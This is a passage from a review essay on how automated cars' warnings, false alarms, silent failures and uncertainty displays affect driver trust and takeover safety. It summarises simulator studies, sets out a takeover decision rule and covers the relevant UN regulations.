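Drivers can be expected to react later without a warning, but the 1.57 s delay is notable because it occurred in the most reliable car. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 31 m in that time. These drivers were busy and had seen the car make no errors before it missed an obstacle, so they had little reason to look up. The figure comes from one miss per driver in a group of 30, but it is consistent with the concern that people are least prepared for failures when automation rarely fails.

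A miss also slowed the next takeover, which is harder to explain because a driver who has just met an obstacle without warning might be expected to watch the road more closely and react faster. Chen and Liu see the delay as a sign that misses leave drivers less ready to take control. The drivers may instead have stopped believing the warnings and checked the road before acting, as Taylor and colleagues suggested about the drivers whose robot gave them false information. Chen and Liu did not measure gaze, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

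Disbelief does not seem to be the whole explanation, because false alarms should then have slowed the next takeover too, and they did not. The published statistics are compatible with a response anywhere from 0.44 s faster to 0.16 s slower after a single false alarm, so any delay is evidently small.

That is reassuring about single false alarms, but it barely tests the cry-wolf effect. Nobody in the experiment heard more than six false alarms in a drive, and real obstacles appeared often enough that ignoring the warnings would soon have led to a collision. The drivers had also learned about both kinds of error during practice. The owner in the invented example would hear dozens of false alarms before her first real warning, with nothing to remind her why the warnings mattered.

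The overall reliability figures also understate how often the car was wrong in the middle of a drive. The researchers put all the errors between the fourth event and the twelfth to keep first and last impressions from dominating the ratings. In a drive at 60 per cent reliability, the car was therefore wrong in six of those nine events. Chen and Liu report that trust improved a little once the warnings were accurate again, but never returned to the level of the most reliable car. However, the drive ended after three more correct events, which gave drivers little evidence that the car had become reliable again.

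### Warnings at the wrong moment

A warning can also identify a real danger but sound at the wrong time. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, tested this with 36 people in a simulated roundabout. The participants drove the car themselves, and a collision warning sounded earlier or later than it was designed to. One group had mostly small timing errors and the other had large ones.

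Trust was higher in the group with small errors, where it rose over time, than in the group with large errors, where it fell. The worse the timing, the lower the drivers' trust and the less safely they drove.

A mistimed warning can resemble a false alarm or a missed warning. If it sounds several seconds early, the driver looks for a danger that isn't there yet and may conclude that the warning was false. If it sounds after she has already begun to brake, it is no more useful than a missed warning. The result suggests that drivers forgive small timing errors, and even come to trust a system that makes them, so a warning doesn't have to be perfectly timed to be credible.

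Findings from manual driving may not carry over to automated cars. A driver steering through a roundabout can check every warning against the traffic she is watching, and because her hands are on the wheel, she can often make up for a late one. A driver absorbed in a film has neither advantage. She would notice fewer small errors, which might preserve her trust, but she would also be much less likely to survive a large one.

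### When the car says nothing

In July 2026, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, which describes an experiment on a car that fails with and without a warning. They recruited 72 people and analysed the data of 50, aged 19 to 39, after discarding sessions in which the simulation had gone wrong.

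The simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at a safe distance for a few minutes and then began to tailgate, cutting the gap from more than 7 s to 3.5 s. When the vehicle ahead slowed and the time to collision dropped below 5 s, the screen showed either "Warning: Please Brake" or nothing. Every participant drove with and without the warning, in light and in heavy traffic. After each run, participants answered three questions about the car on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers.

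| Trust (1–7) | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **With a warning** | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| **Without a warning** | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Trust was much higher when the car gave a warning, by about one point in light traffic and half a point in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic lowered trust only when there was a warning. Without one, average trust was the same in both kinds of traffic, although Correa-Jullian and colleagues single out silent failures in heavy traffic as the worst for trust.

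The three questions measured how well participants understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy they found it. A message that explains what is happening is bound to raise the score for understanding, so part of the difference may not reflect trust.

Trust in automated driving fell sharply over the session. Before the experiment, 74 per cent of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28 per cent did. The share who thought automation safer than driving themselves fell from 58 to 24 per cent. This drop is a sensible response to a car that had started to tailgate on every run, but it doesn't show the effect of silent failures alone, because every participant had experienced both versions. The researchers have left reaction times and crashes for later work, so the published results cover trust and not safety, despite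 the paper's title.

*Under pressure* compared an announced failure with a silent one and found a much smaller effect. In the silent failure, the car's screens did not show the turn signals during an overtaking manoeuvre. The announced failure was a ransomware message on the touchscreen that addressed the driver by name and demanded £200. Neither affected how the car drove, and the car never asked anyone to take over.

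Nine drivers took over after the ransomware message and six after the silent failure, a difference that was not significant. Only one of those six reported noticing the missing signals, so the others must have had other reasons. Fewer drivers went back to their word search after the ransomware message (24 against 32, p = .017). One driver took over after seeing the message and crashed about four seconds later. A single crash proves little, but it suggests that an alarming message can cause an accident in a car that would have driven on safely.

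The silent failures in these two experiments differed in how easy they were to notice. A driver can see and feel the car closing in on the vehicle ahead, but can easily overlook missing turn signals on a screen. A failure can't lower a driver's trust if the driver doesn't notice it.

### One failure in seven drives

Most of these ratings come from a single session that mixed successes and failures, so the effect of any one error is hard to trace. *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University in Virginia, used a cleaner design. A group of 122 students, with an average age of about 20, rode in a simulated Level 2 car seven times, for about 40 minutes in total. They kept their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals, and filled in a 24-item trust questionnaire after every drive.

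The car handled everything in the first three drives and the last three. At the end of the fourth drive, it came to roadworks in its lane. For 38 students, the car steered around the roadworks. For 42, it beeped three times about 6 s before reaching them, and the driver had to take over. For the remaining 42, it drove straight on without a warning.

| | Takeover request | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
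| **Avoided a crash** | 98% | 38% |
| **First response, crashes left out** | 3.20 s | 4.05 s |
| **First response, crashes counted as 5.82 s** | 3.26 s | 5.15 s |
| **Trust after the drive, against the group without an error** | lower, p = .003 | lower, p < .001 |
| **Usefulness after all seven drives, against the same group** | no clear difference, p = .054 | lower, p = .017 |

The difference in crashes is the largest safety effect of a warning in any of the experiments covered so far. One driver out of 42 crashed after the takeover request, and 26 out of 42 crashed without it. The crash rate was therefore about 26 times as high after a silent failure. Mishler writes that a crash was about 70 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

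These drivers had been told to concentrate on the road and were not watching videos. The roadworks were visible for 6 s. Many drivers may have been waiting for the car to change lanes, as it had done around other obstacles. In Munich, where drivers had already received an alert to watch the road, only 3 of 38 hit the pedestrians when the takeover request did not come, although the two hazards are too different for a close comparison.

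The difference in crashes barely appears in the trust ratings. Drivers whose car had asked for help in time lost nearly as much trust as drivers whose car had taken them into the roadworks without warning, and the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .229). Mishler had expected silent failures to reduce trust more, and the ratings did point that way. He had calculated beforehand that the experiment had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect of the type of error. An equivalence test did not establish that the two groups were equal either. These results suggest that silent failures may well reduce trust more than takeover requests do, but by much less than the difference in crashes would imply.

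Trust may have fallen partly because the car did not explain its request, so students who had seen it handle everything else could reasonably interpret the request as a failure. Trust might have fallen less if they had known about the limit beforehand.

The timing of the questionnaire probably matters too. Mishler points to two earlier experiments in which takeover requests did not lower trust. Both measured trust only after three requests, when it may already have recovered.

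### How long a failure is remembered

Trust in Mishler's experiment rose over the first three drives, fell after the failure in the fourth and then rose again. Most of the recovery came in the fifth drive, and trust had stopped rising by the last two. It returned roughly to its level before the first drive, but not to its level just before the failure. Among drivers whose car made no error, trust also stopped rising after the first few drives, so part of the lost trust was early growth that the three faultless drives after the failure could not restore.

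Drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* fully regained their trust within a single drive of about 15 minutes. Their car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 s. These failures came early for half of the 40 participants and late for the other half. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and by 35 per cent after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .63). In the early group, trust was rising again 10 s after the second failure. Drivers also looked at the road more after the failure, but soon went back to their videos.

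Two differences between the studies may explain why trust recovered at different speeds. First, the swerves ended by themselves, whereas most of Mishler's drivers with the silent failure crashed. Crashes can't fully explain the difference, because the drivers who received a takeover request hardly ever crashed and their trust did not fully recover either. Second, *How Can I Trust You?* asked drivers how much they trusted the system "at the moment", while Mishler told his students to rate the system as a whole across all the drives, so the earlier failure still counted.

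Earlier in the same experiment, drivers had adjusted to a riskier drive without any display to help them. Their trust averaged 5.7 out of 7 on a sunny motorway and 3.8 in heavy rain, when the car swerved slightly four times and half their payment was apparently at stake. In the rain, they took control 3.3 times on average, compared with 1.3 in the sun, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42 to 27 per cent.

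By contrast, the uninformed drivers at Loughborough trusted the car as much in moderate fog as in clear conditions. The swerves may explain the difference, because they showed drivers that the car was having trouble. If so, a small, harmless error can itself act as a warning. The experiment can't confirm this, because the risky drive combined rain, swerves and money, and always came second. The researchers argue that the order would, if anything, have weakened their result, because trust usually grows with use.

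People's stated trust can also change faster than their decisions about taking over. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 42 students first watched ten videos in which the car always succeeded or always failed, then videos of a car that was 95, 80 or 70 per cent accurate. Their trust ratings soon matched the later car's accuracy, whichever first ten videos they had seen. But those first videos still affected their answers when the film paused before each critical moment and they had to say whether they would take over.

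Students who had started with the successful car more often made the choice that fitted what the car then did. They may not have judged the car more accurately, though, because it succeeded in most of the later videos, so anyone inclined to leave it alone would usually be right. The students also only said what they would do, and they had nine seconds to think about it.

### Three days with a display that makes mistakes

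Other parts of a display can be wrong too, not just the warnings. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed people the errors of real image-recognition software over three days. Fifty Americans, recruited online, saw an eight-minute video of a drive through the German city of Ulm each morning and evening. The videos presented the drives as rides in a Level 4 or 5 car, so participants did not have to be ready to take over.

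Coloured areas covered the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs that the software had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether it predicted they would cross. There was no separate measure of confidence, so viewers saw the uncertainty through mistakes, such as a coloured area that did not fit its object or an icon that showed a wrong prediction.

| Average rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
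|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (1–5)** | 3.43 | 3.78 | 3.92 |

People also felt safer by the third day (1.60 against 0.94 on a scale from −3 to 3) and found the car more predictable (4.05 against 3.83 out of 5). Mental workload did not change significantly.

Visible mistakes therefore don't necessarily reduce trust. In these videos they also had no consequences, because the car completed every journey safely even when the software misidentified pedestrians. Viewers may have learned that the overlay's mistakes didn't matter, which is a dangerous lesson if the automation depends on the same software. The rise in trust may also have had nothing to do with the overlay. Everyone saw it, and six uneventful rides without any display might have raised trust just as much.

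Testing over three days is still more informative than one long session, because people had time to forget the display and come back to it. But the videos total only 48 minutes, which a commuter would exceed in her first day or two.

### Which error costs more

Only Chen and Liu compared false alarms with misses while keeping the number of errors equal. In their experiment, misses reduced trust and harmed driving more than false alarms did. The other experiments compared silent failures with announced ones, so they can't show how harmful a false alarm is. Silent failures were far worse for safety in Mishler's experiment, but neither of the other two confirms this. The Los Angeles paper reports no reaction times or crashes, and the only crash in the ransomware experiment followed the message, not the silent failure. The results on trust also vary. The warning had a clear advantage in the Los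 Angeles experiment and an uncertain one in Mishler's, while trust did not differ significantly between the ransomware message and the silent failure.

A single miss is probably worse than a single false alarm on both counts. That alone doesn't justify accepting false alarms to avoid misses, because a real car would not make the two errors equally often. In the invented example, the driver experienced 4,995 false alarms and 10 misses. If each type of error reduced trust by a fixed amount, a miss would have to reduce it about 500 times as much as a false alarm for the total losses to be equal.

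Trust can recover between failures to warn that are 10,000 km apart, at least if the driver is unhurt. It has little chance to recover when there is a false alarm every 20 km, although drivers may also stop minding the alarms. Over months of use, false alarms could therefore reduce trust more than failures to warn, even though each false alarm reduces it less.

False alarms could also indirectly harm safety as much as misses do. The car in the example correctly warns of 90 failures and misses 10. If false alarms taught the driver to ignore one warning in nine, she would ignore 10 of the 90 correct ones, and be caught unprepared by as many failures as the car misses. One in nine is not a high rate for warnings that are wrong 56 times out of 57. Chen and Liu's drivers showed no sign of ignoring warnings after one false alarm, but the study's longest run of errors lasted only minutes. A study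 would have to follow real owners for months, with warnings that are nearly always false, to find out whether they would reach that rate.

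## How much uncertainty to disclose if drivers are to keep using the automation

If a car warned of every uncertainty, it would give frequent false alarms, and some drivers would permanently stop using the automation. Whether that matters depends on how well they would drive without it.

### When taking over is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails on the next stretch of road. Let *M* be the loss if it fails while the driver is unprepared, and *T* the loss if the driver takes over when the automation would not have failed. *T* includes the interruption, the effort and any extra danger of driving by hand.

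Leaving the automation on has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Taking over is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *T*, assuming that a takeover costs nothing when the driver really is needed. Taking over is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*T* < *pM*, which means *p* > *T* / (*M* + *T*).

Suppose *M* is 99 and *T* is 1, so the threshold is 1 per cent. In the earlier invented example, only 1 warning in 57 comes before real trouble, so *p* is about 1.8 per cent. This is above the threshold, so the driver should take over, even though it will nearly always prove unnecessary.

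She might drive badly herself in thick fog. If that raises *T* to 11, the threshold rises to 11 in 110, or 10 per cent. The table shows the expected cost of 1,000 such stretches.

| Chance of failure | Leave the automation on | Take over on an easy road (*T* = 1) | Take over in thick fog (*T* = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 99 | 999 | 10,989 |
| **2%** | 1,980 | 980 | 10,780 |
| **20%** | 19,800 | 800 | 8,800 |

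When the automation has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the same warning helps on the easy road but does harm in the fog. A driver who responds to it in the fog by taking over has an expected loss more than five times as high as if she had left the automation on. Weather that raises the car's uncertainty often makes people drive worse too.

The rule need not lead to constant takeovers, even though a crash is thousands of times worse than an interrupted film, because people also crash. If the main harm from a needless takeover is a chance *q* that the driver crashes while driving by hand, then *T* is roughly *q* × *M*, and the threshold becomes *q* / (1 + *q*), which is almost the same as *q* when *q* is small. The driver should then take over only when the car is more likely to fail than she is to crash.

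The driver can also look up and leave the automation on. Suppose watching the road adds a loss of 0.1 but reduces the loss from a failure from 99 to 9, because she is ready for it. Watching is then better than ignoring the road once the probability of failure, *p*, exceeds 0.1 / 90, or about 0.1 per cent. Taking over is better than watching only above 9 per cent on the easy road and above about 55 per cent in the fog. Over a wide range of risks, the best response to the car's uncertainty is therefore to watch the road, as drivers were asked to do in the Munich preparatory alert.

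### How people respond to a stated accuracy

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, built a similar model from people's own ratings of what they stood to gain or lose. They surveyed 315 people in China about three situations: avoiding a collision, overtaking and choosing a route. In each, the car suggested one of two actions and the driver chose one. Participants rated every combination from −10 to 10, on the assumption that the car was always right. These are the averages for avoiding oncoming traffic at a junction:

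| Driver's choice | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| **Don't avoid** | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The model then allows for a car that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right with probability *a* and suggests not avoiding. If the suggestion is wrong, the driver is really in the situation described by the left-hand column. Her expected gains are

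- following the suggestion: *a* × 2.77 + (1 − *a*) × (−3.96)
- avoiding anyway: *a* × 0.25 + (1 − *a*) × 5.57.

Following the car is better than avoiding it when the car is right 90 per cent of the time (2.10 against 0.78), but avoiding is better when it is right 60 per cent of the time (2.38 against 0.08). Zhang and colleagues call the best available total the optimal perceived gain, and the total from people's choices the actual achieved gain.

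The two options are equal when the car is right about 79 per cent of the time. The decision rule gives the same answer. In the rule, *M* is the difference between avoiding and not avoiding when there is real danger (5.57 + 3.96 = 9.53), and *T* is the difference when there is none (2.77 − 0.25 = 2.52). The threshold is *T* / (*M* + *T*) = 2.52 / 12.05, or a 21 per cent chance that the suggestion is wrong.

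Designers should not use that figure, because it would mean driving on despite a one in five chance of meeting oncoming traffic. Participants rated this mistake less than halfway to the bottom of the scale, although the lowest score stood for outcomes such as causing a death. The overtaking ratings are even stranger. Overtaking against the car's advice scored 0.55, while staying behind when the car advised overtaking scored −2.74, although only overtaking risks an accident. Participants may have misread the question, or the two values may be swapped in the published table.

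To see how people decide, Zhang and colleagues had 54 participants watch simulated drives on a monitor and respond to the car's suggestions by pressing a key. Before each drive, the car announced that its accuracy was 60, 90 or 99 per cent. There was no time limit, and people took 3.5 s on average. Their achieved gain was 15.4 per cent below the optimum. Another 54 people, who heard that the car was 90 per cent accurate, had to decide quickly:

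| Time to decide | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|
| **2.5 s** | 24.4% |
| **1.5 s** | 38.4% |
| **0.5 s** | 48.8% |

According to the published ratings, random key presses would fall roughly 60 to 70 per cent short, so decisions made in half a second were only moderately better than guesses. Telling drivers how accurate the car is will probably achieve little if they have no time to think about it.

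However, the shortfall is an imperfect measure of bad decisions. Because of the odd overtaking ratings, somebody who never overtook would score about 85 per cent below the optimum at 90 per cent accuracy, despite making the safer choice every time. People became more cautious about overtaking when rushed, so part of what the researchers call irrational behaviour may come from the ratings. Achieved gain correlated strongly with making the correct choice (0.77 without a time limit and 0.85 with one), but this is weak support for the model because both figures depend on the same key presses.

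The experiment without a time limit offers some evidence that disclosure can lead to disuse. People followed more suggestions when the stated accuracy was higher, but the share they followed stayed below that accuracy. Judging by the ratings, they should have followed every suggestion at 90 and 99 per cent. They apparently treated a 10 per cent error rate as a reason to reject at least one suggestion in ten, without knowing which ones were wrong. However, nobody was driving, and participants did not see the results of their choices, so they had no chance to learn that rejecting suggestions this way does more harm than good.

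### Passing on what the car only half knows

A car in fog may detect an object ahead without being able to identify which lane the object is in. Designers can have the car report this vague information immediately or wait until it has more precise information. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020) compared the two approaches using a belt with 16 vibration motors.

The 14 participants, 13 of them men, drove the simulated car themselves. They tried to keep to 120 km/h on a two-lane motorway in night fog, with about 33 m of visibility. The belt vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, and the vibration grew stronger as the time to collision fell from 9 s towards zero.

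On an open road, the car's sensors worked perfectly and the belt always indicated the correct lane. In a tunnel, the sensors could identify the lane only within 33 m. One version of the belt did not vibrate until then. The other started at 9 s, sweeping its vibration back and forth to show that the vehicle could be in either lane.

| Belt signal | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|
| **Precise, from 9 s** | 3.92 s |
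| **Uncertain, from 9 s** | 2.59 s |
| **Withheld until precise** | 1.24 s |

All three differences were significant. Drivers also reported less workload with the uncertain signal than with no signal, and rated it about as useful as the precise one. When rain affected the sensors but not the drivers' view, they were neutral about the uncertain signal, presumably because they could see the traffic themselves.

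The benefit probably came from the early warning. The relevant vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h, so the driver closed a gap of 33 m in 3 s. The belt gave no warning until the situation was certain, which left drivers 3 s instead of a possible 9 s.

Every vibration of the belt signalled a real vehicle, and only the vehicle's lane was uncertain. There were therefore no false alarms, which are the main drawback of early warnings on real roads. The experiment also had no automation to switch off, so it can't show whether uncertain signals make drivers stop using it. It does suggest that designers should not treat vague information as worthless.

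Driessen's (2019) master's thesis, *Feeling Uncertain*, reports the same experiment as the publication of the same title, so the two are not independent evidence. The thesis adds comments from participants. One would like such a belt in their own car but would "probably be tempted to drive faster", which would offset some of the added safety. Another could not tell whether the belt's signal was meant to convey uncertainty or was just too imprecise to read.

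### Showing the uncertainty all the time

A continuous display, such as Helldin's bars or the Loughborough heartbeat, lets the driver choose the level of uncertainty at which she responds. The right level depends on information the car does not have, such as whether she is tired, unused to fog or willing to give up her book for a small gain in safety. The display also shows her when the risk is rising, before the car issues a takeover request.

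The main objection is that drivers have to decide what to do based on a reading, and many will decide badly. Zhang's participants rejected too many suggestions from an accurate car even when they had a plain percentage and unlimited time. A row of bars is harder to interpret, and checking it takes effort, as the heartbeat drivers reported.

It is less clear whether continuous disclosure makes people give up the automation. Drivers in the Loughborough simulator could not take over before the alarm, so the experiment with the best data on graded trust cannot show whether they would have stopped using the automation. Most of Hopkins's drivers waited for the red line, but without it, more might have taken over at the first drop.

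Designers could reduce the problem by attaching an instruction to each part of the scale. A bar chart with zones for "carry on", "watch the road" and "take over" would still show gradual changes, but drivers would no longer have to guess at what level they should act.

### Speaking up only above a threshold

If the driver's best action changes only at certain levels of risk, the car can stay silent between them. In the invented example, it would give one message at 0.1 per cent, telling the driver to watch the road, and another at 9 per cent, telling the driver to take over. Drivers would have no uncertainty display to monitor and fewer reminders that the car is imperfect.

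A small trial by Zhang and colleagues supports warning selectively. Eight people from a university campus made decisions in three conditions: the car beeped before every suggestion, never beeped, or beeped only in the kinds of situation where earlier participants had decided poorly under time pressure. People achieved 79.0 per cent of the optimum with selective beeps, 40.5 per cent with constant beeps and 29.0 per cent with none. One participant said that continuous beeping made people indifferent to it. With eight participants and 12 decisions each per condition, the percentages are very rough.

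The objection to this policy is that silence can mean several things. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the driver hears nothing whether the chance of failure is 0.9 per cent or 0.001 per cent, although the first is 900 times the second. She also hears nothing if the car has not detected the danger. Three drivers in Munich crashed while waiting for a takeover request that never came, and drivers learn to wait in the same way under a threshold policy.

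*Feeling Uncertain* raises a related problem for cars that decide when the driver needs help. If such a car stays silent because it judges that the driver has seen a hazard, she cannot tell whether the car detected the hazard at all. A light showing that the system is on would not help her tell, because it would stay lit in both cases.

Somebody must also choose the threshold in advance for all drivers. A needless takeover is much worse for a nervous driver in fog than for a confident one on an empty road, and the car may be unable to detect which of them is driving.

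### Fitting the message to the driver's trust

A car could instead disclose more uncertainty to drivers who trust the automation too much and reassure those who trust it too little. To do this, it must estimate the driver's trust during the drive and compare the estimate with what the automation can do.

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) models trust and workload together, because information that calibrates trust can also overload the driver. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the important quantities are hidden. The car updates its estimate of the driver's hidden state after each observation and picks the action with the best expected result over time.

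*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes observations that such a method can use. Accepting a recommendation is a sign of trust, and response time is a sign of workload. In an invented example, the car starts out 50 per cent sure that its driver trusts it. Trusting drivers accept 90 per cent of its recommendations and wary ones 60 per cent. If she accepts one, the car becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 per cent

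sure that she trusts it. If she refuses, the figure drops to 20 per cent. The car could then explain more to a wary driver, unless her slow responses suggested that she was already overloaded.

Estimates like these are accurate only to the extent that drivers' behaviour reflects their trust. A driver may refuse a recommendation because she has seen a cyclist, not because she distrusts the car. In the simulator study for *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), participants instead reported changes in their trust by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. This is more direct but would be a nuisance on a daily commute.

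Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) tested messages that changed with the driver's trust. Their system for a Level 3 car detected how much drivers trusted it, then warned those who trusted it too much and encouraged those who trusted it too little. Trust fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the average time with miscalibrated trust dropped by about 40 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that adaptive messages can work, although the method still requires somebody to decide how much trust the car deserves.

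Correcting drivers' trust may not correct their behaviour. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that takeover decisions still reflected earlier experience after trust ratings had adjusted. A car that stops warning drivers once their stated trust looks right might therefore stop too early.

Designers could also sort drivers into types. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed data from 70 students who played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car and rated their trust every 25 s. Each student encountered eight events. The car issued correct takeover requests at all eight for one group, gave four false alarms among its eight requests for another, and missed four events for the third. A clustering program then sorted the students into three profiles based on 48 items,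 including their personality, emotions and trust ratings.

| Profile | Students | Average trust during the drive (0–1) | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believers** | 31 | 0.69, tending to rise | Show the car's limits clearly |
| **Oscillators** | 23 | 0.61, following recent events | Perform consistently and adapt the level of automation |
| **Disbelievers** | 16 | 0.45, low or falling | Train drivers and explain actions in advance |

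A statistical model could assign students to the right profile with 89 per cent accuracy, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the profiles and the model were based on the same items. The most informative item was which of the three groups the student had been in, so some students may have been classed as "disbelievers" partly because they were given a worse car. The next most informative items were the emotions students said they would expect to feel towards automated cars. Students rated these only after the drive, too late for the ratings to guide the choice of display. Nobody tested the suggested designs.

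Another option is to change how the car drives and keep its messages the same. In *Toward Trust-calibrated Customized Vehicle Automation*, Liu proposes combining customised automation with trust calibration. If a driver is uneasy because the car follows too closely, a longer gap might help more than another message.

The main objection to adapting messages to each driver's trust is that two people in the same fog could receive different accounts of the same risk. It is acceptable for the car to give a wary driver a longer explanation and a trusting driver a louder warning, but not to tell the wary driver that the risk is lower.

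### When persuasion stops being honest

Sometimes drivers would be safer if they left the automation on. Hock and colleagues (2016), in *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving*, examine feedback meant to persuade them to do so. This feedback is the opposite of an uncertainty display because it is meant to convince drivers of the car's ability.

Such persuasion serves the driver when the decision rule favours leaving the automation on. In the thick fog of the invented example, the chance of failure is 2 per cent and the threshold for taking over is 10 per cent, so the driver should not take over. The car could truthfully tell her, "I manage 98 of 100 stretches like this one, and visibility is too poor for you to drive safely," which would give her the facts she needs to make the better choice.

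On an easy road with the same 2 per cent risk, the threshold for taking over is 1 per cent, so the driver should take over. "I manage 98 of 100 stretches like this one" is still true, but if the car says it to stop her from taking over, it is using an accurate number to lead her to the worse choice. The message therefore has to be truthful and also support the decision she would make if she had all the car's information about the risk.

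"Everything is under control" hides the 2 per cent and might also stop her from watching the road, even though watching is better in this example than either taking over or ignoring the road. A more honest message would be "I can drive here, but please watch the road."

A manufacturer may want drivers to use the automation because they have paid for it, or because long journeys without a takeover look good in advertising. Neither reason should affect the driver's decision. A practical test of a reassuring message is whether the company would be willing to show her the estimate behind it. If seeing "2 per cent" would give her good reason to change her mind, the message reassured her only because she didn't know the number.

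A system that encourages drivers to keep using the automation when the risk is low should also urge them to take over when it is high. Otherwise, it is just promoting the automation. Azevedo-Sa's system at least meets this standard, because it both warned and encouraged drivers.

### What the regulations require

Two United Nations regulations set out what cars with automation must tell their drivers in countries that apply them. One of them, UN Regulation 157, covers Level 3 automated lane keeping. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

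Under the amended text, the car must show the driver whether the system is active and whether a fault affects it. It must also present a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, with a visual signal and either sound or vibration. The signal must become more insistent within 4 s. The system must keep driving while it waits for a response. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it may not begin to do so until at least 10 s after the request unless there is a severe failure.

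Many of the simulated cars gave drivers less protection than a car that keeps driving for 10 s after the alarm. At Loughborough, for instance, the automation switched off as soon as the alarm sounded. Uncertainty displays may therefore look more valuable in such experiments than they would in a car that gives drivers those 10 s.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. The car must tell the driver what state the system is in, monitor whether she is still engaged in driving, and give escalating warnings if she is not. It must also notify her when the system detects that it has reached its limits. Manufacturers must provide information about those limits and must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

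Neither regulation requires the car to display how uncertain it is. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer declares which types of situation will lead to a takeover request and must satisfy the approval authority that the system recognises them. The manufacturer can add bars, a light strip or a preparatory alert, or show nothing until the request. A car whose chance of failure rises from 0.001 to 0.9 per cent can comply with both regulations without informing the driver, as long as it has not reached a limit that requires a warning.
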